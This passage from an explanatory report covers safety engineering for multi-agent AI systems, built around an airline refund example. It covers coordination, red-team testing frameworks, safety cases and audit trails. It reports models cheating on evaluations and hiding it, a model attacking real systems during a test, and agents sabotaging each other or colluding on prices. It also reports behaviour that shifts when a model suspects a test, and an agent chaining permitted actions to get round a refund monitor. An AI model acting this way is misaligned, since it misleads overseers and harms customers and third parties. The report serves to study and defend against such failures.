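The airline's refund policy has the same gap as the budget. Rule 8 requires staff approval for a refund that would bring total refunds on the booking above €1,000, but the monitor locks only the ticket being refunded while it checks the request. If two agents each request €600 at the same time for different tickets on one booking, the monitor finds no earlier refunds in either check and allows both, so the airline pays €1,200 without staff approval. The monitor has to lock everything the rule refers to, which here is the whole booking.

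Write skew can also involve facts rather than money. Sterling built the coordinator for medical billing in Arizona, where a public insurer pays for up to three detailed drug tests in 90 days if the patient has been abstinent for at least that long. A patient has one such test, and three days later a simpler test detects opioids. His doctor orders another detailed test to confirm the result. A billing agent that still lists him as abstinent would predict that the insurer will pay. But the relapse has moved him to a category that allows one detailed test a week, so the insurer will refuse to pay for the second.

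### What a coordinator costs

Handling proposals one at a time limits speed. He and Yu measured 12.4 milliseconds per check for their cloud software, and at that rate a coordinator could decide about 80 proposals a second. A language model that needed five seconds per decision would manage 12 a minute. Sterling therefore leaves the difficult judgments to the agents and gives the coordinator only a checklist.

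People are even slower. Sterling's proofs assume that when the coordinator refers a case to a person, all other activity stops until the person decides, so that the facts can't change in the meantime. An airline could not stop every refund while one bereavement claim waited for staff, but it could freeze just that booking if no rule connected it to others.

The group also depends on the coordinator. If it fails, no agent can spend anything, and an attacker who controls it controls the whole budget. The airline can reduce this dependence by using the coordinator only for rules that involve several agents and checking the rest locally. It could also replace the coordinator with fixed limits of $45,000 for A and $55,000 for B, but B could then never make its $60,000 purchase, even in a month when A spent nothing.

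### When no agent checks the whole

A coordinator enforces written limits, but many group failures involve no such limit. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an early taxonomy, sorted the failures it observed into poor system design, misalignment between agents and gaps in verifying the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one failure in three was miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification.

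A taxonomy of failures in agent teams doesn't show whether a single agent would have done better, but later studies compared the two. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites two of these studies. In a test of 260 configurations, coordination lowered accuracy on tasks with sequential steps. In the other study, simulated firms of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned.

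Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. They asked either one agent or a team of agents on the same model to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program then made this decision for 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one each program missed.

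In the team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its results in one team reliably predicted its results in another.

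Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the record of every run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team these three behaviours explained:

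| Change | Gain in share of cases caught | Part explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document together | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead could change any file, whoever had written it. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The document hardly affected whether the programmers tested their work or noticed problems, so it probably made them more cautious in their own parts of the program.

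These estimates do not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, though the success of the safety lead also supports that explanation. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic. The study also assumes that the single agent balanced safety and cost correctly, and the teams that missed more cases spent less.

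Agents in a real attack may have behaved similarly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence so far that any agent in a swarm of OpenAI agents tried to report or stop the attack. At the airline, one agent should follow each bereavement claim from the first message to the payment, with the authority to halt the cancellation or the refund.

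### One agent per customer, or one for everyone?

The agents in those teams worked towards the same goals. Agents that act for different people may not. Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in which several users draw on one limited resource, and compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order:

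| Shared resource | What the score measures | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% / 60% | 70% / 45% |

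In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. With the group orders, the special request often arrived too late. It was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of runs, but it reached that agent's input before the order was placed in only 47% to 67%. Direct messages did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without them, perhaps because the agents could already read shared patient notes.

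A remedy that worked in one setting could therefore fail in another. In groups of four and eight, a team lead told to get the most value from the computing budget did better than the shared agent. For the group orders, allowing only a lead to check out rescued 47% of Opus 5's failed runs, but 46% succeeded when rerun without any change. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73%. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. Separate agents need not do worse than a shared one, but the designer has to find out why a particular team is failing.

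The shared agent also has access to every user's information, a privacy risk that these scores don't measure. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which older models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tests on summarising meetings, despite explicit instructions to protect it. The airline can avoid much of this risk by combining separate agents with a simple coordinator. The coordinator needs ticket numbers and amounts to allocate seats or enforce a refund limit, but it doesn't need the letter about a customer's father.

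### Agents that make the same choice at once

Agents that run on the same model often respond to the same situation in the same way, so hundreds of them can make the same bad choice. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

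Small differences between agents can help a group complete more jobs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs. With one model, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average. Giving every agent the same number in its instructions reduced this to 5.12, while giving each a different number raised it to 7.25. The different numbers made the agents' choices within each group more varied. Another model made the same choice whatever number it received, so the method does not always work.

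Conflicting instructions can also lead agents to work against each other. Anthropic told three agents, each initially unaware of the others, to rewrite the same software in three different programming languages. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs to shut down each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with two older models, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. Someone with authority over all three agents could have ended the conflict by withdrawing two of the instructions.

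### Who can act when the agents have different owners?

In many systems nobody has that authority. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute based a framework on this, written for the Australian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute. The framework sorts systems into three tiers by how much governance their agents share.

| Tier | Typical new failures | Possible controls | Who can apply them |
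|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | Misread handoffs, errors that spread, agreement on a wrong answer, data leaking between users | Fixed formats for handoffs, a check of the result against the original task, different models, narrower permissions | That organisation |
| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | Different meanings for the same term, deceptive bargaining, overuse of shared resources, collusion on prices | Agreed definitions, joint testing, quotas, shared logs, delays before a deal becomes final | Each organisation for its own agents, and the members or platform operator for everything between them |
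| Open: no common authority | Unknown counterparties, one agent posing as many | Very limited actions, or voluntary standards with identity and reputation systems | Each organisation can restrict its own agents, but the shared systems need collective action |

Each tier adds its own risks to those of the tier below. An organisation can also enter a higher tier without noticing. The airline may regard its assistant as a single system, but once a customer uses an AI agent to talk to it, the airline no longer governs every agent in the conversation.

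Price collusion shows why it matters who can apply a control. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, and they matched each other's prices to the penny even without a direct way to communicate. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models. Sellers profit from collusion at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to apply the controls voluntarily, and the marketplace has to require them.

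### One shortage in three tiers

Consider an airline that cancels an afternoon flight and has 40 free seats on the evening one.

In the singular tier, the airline's website agent and call-centre agent each find the same 40 free seats and promise 30 of them. This is the same as the budget problem, and the airline can solve it alone by having a coordinator grant the seats one at a time.

In the federated tier, a partner airline also sells seats on the flight. Each airline's agent reserves 20 seats for passengers who might need them. Neither agent breaks a rule, but some of the seats stay empty while other passengers wait. The first airline could limit its own reservations, but the partner's agent might take the seats it gives up. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails for this reason, and they cite simulations in which language models usually exhausted fisheries and pastures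 that they could have used sustainably. The partners therefore need to agree on a quota, and their shared booking platform has to enforce it and release unused reservations.

In the open tier, the passengers' own agents compete for the seats. The airline allows one reservation per passenger, but one agent poses as 30 passengers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' (2026) summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* lists three defences: a system that gives each person only one basic credential, identities that show when several agents have the same owner, and software that looks for suspicious clusters of accounts. The airline can't build the first two for the whole internet. It can ask for a ticket number from the cancelled flight because it issued those tickets, but a business dealing with strangers has no such record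 to check.

### What identity and delegation records add

An agent identity is a lasting identifier that links each running copy of an agent to a person responsible for it. If ten copies of a refund agent share one password, no one can tell from the log which copy made a payment or for whom.

A delegation record shows who passed which authority to whom. When the airline's claims agent asks the refund agent to pay the bereaved customer, the record might read:

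```
from:     claims agent 12, for the logged-in customer
to:       refund agent 7
may:      refund this ticket, up to €380, to the original card
expires:  15:00 today
```

An agent can pass on only authority that it holds, so permissions can shrink along the chain but never grow. This prevents what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a baggage agent with no right to pay refunds asks the refund agent to pay one, and the refund agent treats the request as approved. Software that checks the delegation record rejects the request. The expiry time also stops a forgotten agent from continuing to act after the agent that started it has shut down.

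Software has to check the record each time an agent acts. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations that last several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller is another organisation, so the company can't simply reverse the deal.

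Shared protocols give handoffs between agents a fixed format. If a travel request has a field for the departure airport and the field is empty, the booking agent can ask instead of guessing. But agents can still interpret the same entry differently. An order for 18 units of coffee on 03-07-2026 could mean 18 bags on 7 March to the buyer and 18 crates on 3 July to the supplier.

The evidence for these measures is uneven. Within one organisation, they extend access controls that companies already use for staff and software. Between organisations, suppliers may adopt incompatible identity standards, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. In open environments, Reid and colleagues describe the identity and reputation systems as largely immature. They present their controls as workable in principle, but do not measure how much each one reduces failures. *Aligning AI Teams*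 and *Worse Together* tested leads, instructions and message checks, but not identity or delegation records.

Knowing which agent did something is also not always enough. In a public experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing that the file had no source would probably have helped more than the name of the agent that made it.

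Some harms cannot be traced to a single responsible party. If 200 passengers' agents each reserve one seat at the same moment and the booking system collapses, a complete log will contain only 200 reasonable requests, and contracts or the law will have to determine who pays.

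## How can a whole system be tested before release?

Before release, the airline can test the model alone, each component, and the assembled assistant. These tests answer different questions:

| What the team tests | Example | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Give it the current bereavement rule and 200 written claims | It can apply the rule when it has the right text | The search may supply last year's page |
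| Component | Send the refund tool the same request twice | The tool rejects the second request | Two tools may pay the same refund |
| Assembled system | Have a simulated customer ask for a refund while testers delay the payment confirmation | The parts work together in this situation | Situations that nobody tried |

Component tests are quick and precise. A team can test the €1,000 approval limit with refunds of €999.99, €1,000 and €1,000.01 in less than a second. System tests come closest to what customers will experience, but they are slow, and a failure doesn't immediately show which part caused it.

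### Small error rates over many steps

Good results for single steps can hide poor results for whole tasks. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of completing 20 steps without an error, so nearly one run in five would contain at least one. To complete 95% of 20-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to get 99.74% of steps right, which is about one error per 390 steps.

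Real errors are rarely independent. An assistant that misreads the fare type at step 2 may make wrong decisions at steps 5, 9 and 14. Errors then cluster in fewer runs, so more than 82% of runs would be error-free at the same error rate per step. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. The team therefore has to run whole tasks to find out how often the agent succeeds.

### How many successful trials are enough?

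Suppose the airline simulates 300 refund requests and finds no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 4.9%. The airline can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 refund requests a month, that could still mean 100 wrong payments.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and meeting the one-in-a-million target that engineers may set for dangerous machines would take about three million. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

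The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of real requests. Running the same 30 cases ten times each gives much less information than running 300 different cases. The limit also doesn't apply to fraudsters, who will search for a request that works and then repeat it.

### How to build a test for an agent

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, describe an automated testing framework called VERA. They define a test case as σ = ⟨*g*, *s*₀, *V*⟩, where *g* is the violation that the test tries to cause, *s*₀ is the starting state, and *V* is a program that checks whether the violation happened. At the airline, *g* might be a refund to a card that did not pay for the ticket. A run would then work like this:

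1. Software creates a fresh, isolated copy of the environment. VERA's has email, payment, messaging, code-hosting and web search services, which agents use through 72 tool functions.
2. A recorded script sets up the starting state, such as a booking paid for with the customer's own card.
3. A second agent plays the user for up to ten turns. It sees the tested agent's replies and tool calls, and it rewords its request if the agent refuses.
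4. Software between the agent and its tools can add malicious text to a result or replace the result entirely. Here, it could add a remark that head office has approved a refund to a new card.
5. The checking program looks for a payment to the new card.

The checking program first uses the final state of the environment. If that doesn't show whether a violation occurred, the program uses the tool calls. It uses the agent's reply only if the reply itself could be the violation, for example by revealing a password. This order matters because an agent may say it refused a refund that it actually paid.

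### From published risks to 1,600 test cases

Feng and colleagues used a model to extract 124 kinds of harm, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment from about 800 papers. These could combine in 286,440 ways. Sampling and filtering left 39,078 candidate goals, and 1,600 of these became working test cases. Each case has a version with an ordinary task, one with a hostile user, and one with both a hostile user and altered tool results.

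A new category needed support from at least five papers or attack scenarios, so this method will probably miss hazards specific to one company. The airline would still need its own hazard analysis to identify a late payment confirmation as a case to test.

Feng and colleagues tested four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table shows percentages of runs:

| Outcome | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
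|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task completed | 80.1 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.5 |
| Violation with a hostile user | 95.2 | 91.1 | 82.8 | 93.4 | 90.6 |
| Violation with a hostile user and altered tool results | 93.1 | 95.8 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 |

These violation rates are very high, but they apply to a persistent attacker who can see the agent's tool calls and do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The frameworks ran on several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and newer models may resist more of the attacks.

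Feng and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap between the first two rows to the attacking agent's ability to adapt. That comparison is unsound because an ordinary task succeeds only if every required result is correct, while an attack succeeds with a single violation. A crashed run counts as neither a success nor a violation, so OpenClaw, which crashed more often, looks less useful and safer than it would otherwise.

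The checking programs are another weakness, because a model wrote them and Feng and colleagues report no human check of their correctness. If the attacking agent reports that it failed, VERA records no violation without running the checking program, so it misses any violation that the attacker overlooked.

Large samples also take a lot of compute. The median run used 155,000 input tokens, so the 3,000 trials needed for a limit of one in 1,000 would use roughly 465 million.

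### Scoring safety and usefulness together

An agent can look safe by doing very little, so some benchmarks also score useful work. The benchmark in *ToolHazard* (2026) has 87 tasks, with an average of about 16 steps, and 512 tools. It plants instructions in the environment using six templates. Programs then check the final state to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. Each cell below gives those two percentages, in that order:

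| Attack template | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 81 / 1 | 82 / 4 |
| Important template | 81 / 51 | 81 / 23 |
| Multi-turn | 70 / 33 | 83 / 24 |
| Decision hijacking | 72 / 45 | 80 / 36 |
| Reasoning criteria | 77 / 45 | 82 / 63 |
| Tool selection | 77 / 59 | 80 / 33 |

A team that tried only the first template would conclude that both models were almost immune. The choice of template also affects which model looks safer, since GPT-5 did better against "reasoning criteria" and Gemini did better against "tool selection".

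Separate rates for task completion and attack success don't show how often an agent was both safe and useful. Under "tool selection", GPT-5 completed 77% of tasks, while 59% of attacks succeeded. If both figures cover the same runs, the agent could have been both safe and useful in anywhere from 18% to 41% of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that combines a joint score for safety and usefulness with the delay that safety checks add and the share of safety rules that software can formally check.

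*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often agents refuse legitimate requests and whether results hold up across repeated runs. Its preliminary results for 13 models include failures that appeared only after several safe steps, which a short test would miss.

### Contracts between components

No team can test every combination of components and conditions. Assume-guarantee reasoning reduces the problem by giving each component a contract that states the property it guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Engineers then check that the other components' guarantees satisfy those assumptions.

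At the airline, the search tool could guarantee that it returns the current fare page, assuming that the index contains only current pages. The model could guarantee that its answer matches the page, assuming that the page is current. Together, these contracts mean that the customer hears the current rule. If last year's page is still in the index, the search tool's assumption is false, and the customer hears the wrong deadline even if the model summarises the page accurately. Checking the page's date would find this fault, but more tests of the model would not.

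Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this idea to agents whose components sometimes fail. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents:

- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings.
- The operational layer checks current conditions. It blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in the room.
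- The functional layer controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that the checks need separate layers because the information they need becomes available at different times. For the airline, the layers might check that the customer confirmed the refund, that the booking is up to date, and that the payment goes through exactly once. This approach fits less closely when the software doesn't control a moving machine.

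### Combining the probabilities

Suppose the three layers work correctly in 95%, 90% and 92% of runs. These numbers are illustrative, and a run is safe only if all three layers work. If the team knows nothing about how the failures overlap, it has to assume that they never coincide:

P(safe) ≥ 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

With more data, the team can measure how each layer performs when the earlier ones have worked. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the operational layer might then succeed 94% of the time and the functional layer 96%:

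P(safe) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

One failure is enough to make a run unsafe here, so if individual failure rates stay the same, more overlap between failures means fewer unsafe runs. But overlap is dangerous in guardrails that all look for the same attack.

Bensalem and colleagues also present a formula that starts with 0.77 and adds the rate at which each pair of layers fails together. The result is an upper bound on safety because the formula leaves out the correction for runs in which all three layers fail, but they call it a lower bound. In their example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact value for the same inputs is 0.826. A team that relied on it could overestimate how safe its system is.

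A low success rate in one layer can outweigh improvements in the others. If the operational layer's success rate fell to 75%, the guaranteed minimum would fall from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising the other two layers' success rates to 99% would bring it back up to only 0.73.

A false assumption is worse, because the functional layer's 96% came from runs in which the earlier layers had worked and doesn't apply to other runs. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees to weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong. That requires a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, which nobody has yet developed for language models. The proposal also has not been tested experimentally, and the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because each step of a run depends on the previous ones.

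### From test results to a safety case

Test results become useful for a release decision when they support specific claims in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The airline might argue that its assistant pays the refunds its rules allow and no others:

| Claim | Evidence | A change that would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference monitor is the only route to the payment service | List of every password and key that can move money | A new voucher tool with its own access to payments |
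| The monitor applies the refund rules correctly | Tests at the limits of each rule, and a rerun of last year's refunds | An edited rule |
| The monitor has correct booking data | Comparison of sampled records with the original tickets | A move to a new database |
| The assistant requests a refund for customers who qualify | 300 simulated conversations | A new model or changed instructions to it |
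| Staff decide bereavement claims correctly | Second review of a sample of decisions | A redesigned approval screen |

The table also shows what to retest when the model changes. The first three claims still hold, because they concern software and data outside the model. But the 300 conversations with the old model no longer support the fourth claim, so the team has to run them again with the new one. Bensalem and colleagues similarly conclude that the contracts can remain valid after a change of model, but the probabilities have to be measured again. The airline should also make sure that its provider cannot replace the model without notice.

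A single sentence in the instructions can change how a model behaves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that tempted models to take an improper shortcut. When the instructions included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one environment and a few days' work, but it suggests that the same instruction can have very different effects after a model update.

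AI developers make similar arguments about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight main claims about misalignment, with sub-claims and limitations. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

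For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the argument instead of writing a new one. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, it considered three of the eight claims weaker and the other five unchanged. Thezvi fears that this method lets a company dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. The airline could guard against that by rebuilding its safety case from scratch once a year, even if no single update seemed to require it.

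### Unreliable graders

A grader that relies on an agent's own account of its behaviour will often be wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked afterwards, the models admitted the behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI believes it caught all the cheating in these results, according to National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”*.

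Human graders can be misled too. At first, peralice thought some of the flags on Fable 5.2's runs were false alarms, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its explanations differed from those in its code.

Learned graders may also lose accuracy on unfamiliar cases. The best version of the guard model AgentDoG judged 92.8% of runs correctly in its developers' test, but AgentDoG reached only 49.0% on Feng and colleagues' cases. The airline can check its own grader by inserting known wrong refunds into the test records and counting how many the grader finds. Staff should also review some of the runs that passed, since those runs would include any violation the grader missed.

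### Test environments that are too artificial or too real

Simulated customers may write clear sentences and give the right ticket number the first time. An assistant that handles them well might still fail with a grieving customer who sends five sentence fragments and a photograph.

Tests in more realistic environments can harm real people. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

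*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

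AISI has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs such tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The airline can avoid the problem by testing the assistant with a copy of its payment service that has no access to real money.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave differently during it, so good results may not carry over to real use. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

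Anthropic also measures, more narrowly, whether a model's internal activity links its awareness of a test to a specific choice. It found this link in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

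Evidence on that question is mixed. Anthropic found only modest effects for Sonnet 5, released earlier in 2026. Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7% when it was told outright that it was in a benchmark, which suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. However, most tests give a much weaker cue.

A model may recognize a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions being tested is not enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that the internal activity of each partly distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said it suspected a test too often for the results to be reliable. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that the rate of such remarks may depend on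 the character that a developer gives the model, though its evidence is one run per question. The airline should therefore measure the rate with its own instructions in place.

For some of the airline's claims, it hardly matters whether the model detects that it is being tested. The reference monitor, for example, rejects a refund to the wrong card either way. The problem affects behaviour that depends on the model, such as whether it tells a bereaved customer about an exception she hasn't asked for.

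To test that behaviour, the airline could run the assistant on real requests before release without letting it reply or act. Staff would handle each request as usual and then compare their decision with the assistant's draft. Real requests would contain few signs of a test. If the assistant did noticeably worse on them than on equally difficult simulated requests, the airline would know not to rely on the simulated results. The drafts would contain personal data, so the airline's deletion rules would have to cover them too.

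## How is a running system monitored and audited?

Tests before release cover only the situations someone tried. Once the airline's assistant is serving real customers, staff have to monitor it so they can notice when it goes wrong and stop it if there is still time. They also have to find out afterwards what happened. An audit examines the system or its records more thoroughly than monitoring does, often months later, and an incident investigation does the same for a single event. All of this depends on a good record of what the system did.

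### What a trace has to contain

A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results in one run. It should let someone who was not involved reconstruct a decision. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant refused her a bereavement refund of €380 because she had asked after departure. She insists that she asked before. This is a shortened version of the trace:

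| Step | Time | Component | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Chat | Customer writes that her father has died and asks for a refund |
| 2 | 14:02 | Search | Returns the bereavement rule, version 7 (current) |
| 3 | 14:03 | Booking database | €380, non-refundable, departs 15:30 |
| 4 | 14:04 | Model, with instructions version 31 | Asks for a death certificate and offers to cancel the seat |
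| 5 | 14:06 | Booking tool | Cancels the ticket after the customer presses "confirm" |
| 6 | 16:05 | Claims software 4.2 | Receives the certificate and opens a claim dated 16:05 |
| 7 | 16:06 | Refund request | €380 to the original card, confirmed by the customer |
| 8 | 16:06 | Reference monitor, policy version 12 | Denies the refund under rule 10, because the claim is dated after departure |
| 9 | 16:06 | Model | Tells the customer that she asked too late |

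The customer is right. The search found the current rule, and the monitor applied its policy correctly to the date it was given. The fault is in step 6, because the claims software opens a claim only when a document arrives. An employee who saw only the last two steps would probably have confirmed the refusal.

The version numbers let an auditor rerun a step with the same software and rules. Step 8 will give the same result every time, but the model might write something different in step 4, so the trace has to keep the model's exact original output. The software around the model should write the record, because if staff asked the model why it refused, it would probably repeat that the claim was late.

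Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, list having no record of an agent's actions as a separate threat, because nobody can then determine which tool call or decision caused a failure. Their open-source software runs an agent's tools, checks its permissions and records events in a fixed structure that a team can replay. They claim that this makes the agent easier to inspect and control, but not that it makes the agent safe.

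### AgentOps and a common format

A system is observable if engineers can work out what is happening inside it from what it records. In 2024, Liming Dong, Qinghua Lu and Liming Zhu of CSIRO's Data61 reviewed tools for observing agents and wrote a taxonomy of what to record. They call this area AgentOps, after DevOps, the practice of building and operating software as one continuous job.

The Data61 group organises its taxonomy around spans. A span records the start and end of one piece of work and links it to the larger piece of work it belongs to. Ordinary software already uses spans for operations such as database queries. The group added the parts specific to agents, including planning, reasoning, tool calls, guardrails and evaluations. In the refund trace, the monitor's check would be a span inside the refund request, which would be a span inside the conversation. The taxonomy is a checklist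 of what to record, not a measure of how much faster a team with these records finds faults.

Different tools also need to use the same names for what they record, or an auditor can't follow a run from one tool to the next. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI that define operations such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and fields such as `gen_ai.request.model` for the model requested and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` for the number of input tokens. OpenTelemetry published these conventions as work in progress, so the names can change between versions.

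By default, the conventions leave out the text of messages, which may be long and private. The airline would then know that a refund request ran at 16:06 and how long it took, but not what the customer wrote at 14:02. It would have to decide which text to keep, and it would also have to add its own fields for the policy version, the deciding rule and the date of the claim.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

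A trace is weak evidence in a dispute if the airline can edit it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats audit records as part of the system that controls the agent. One "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may go ahead, taking into account who delegated the task and what has already happened in the session. Four other planes carry out the decision through a company's existing network, identity, endpoint (the machine on which the agent runs) and data controls.

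For an approved refund, the identity plane might issue a password that works for one payment, while the network plane opens a connection only to the payment service. Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, defer it, roll it back, escalate it to a person, modify the request or narrow the agent's permissions. A single record links the decision to what each plane did, so an investigator does not have to match five separate logs by timestamp.

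The records are tamper-evident, which means that changes leave signs. A common way to do this is to give each record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If someone changed the date in step 6, that record's fingerprint and all the later ones would no longer match. A person with control of the whole log could recalculate them all, so the airline should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside organisation. These measures don't correct a record that was wrong when the software wrote it, as step 6 was.

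Tallam also wants incomplete records to be useful. For example, if the payment record were lost, a surviving record that the agent was authorized to make one refund of up to €380 would still rule out a larger refund, provided the controls worked.

In tests of the decision software, investigators could have reconstructed every decision, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. The tests did not include a live agent, and Tallam argues for the design's main guarantees but does not formally prove them.

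### Single actions and whole runs

A reference monitor checks one request at a time, so some agents can use a series of permitted actions to get a result it has blocked. Suppose the airline's monitor blocks a refund for a non-refundable ticket. The assistant, which has permission to change fares, then moves the customer to a refundable fare and requests the refund again, and Rule 9 now allows it.

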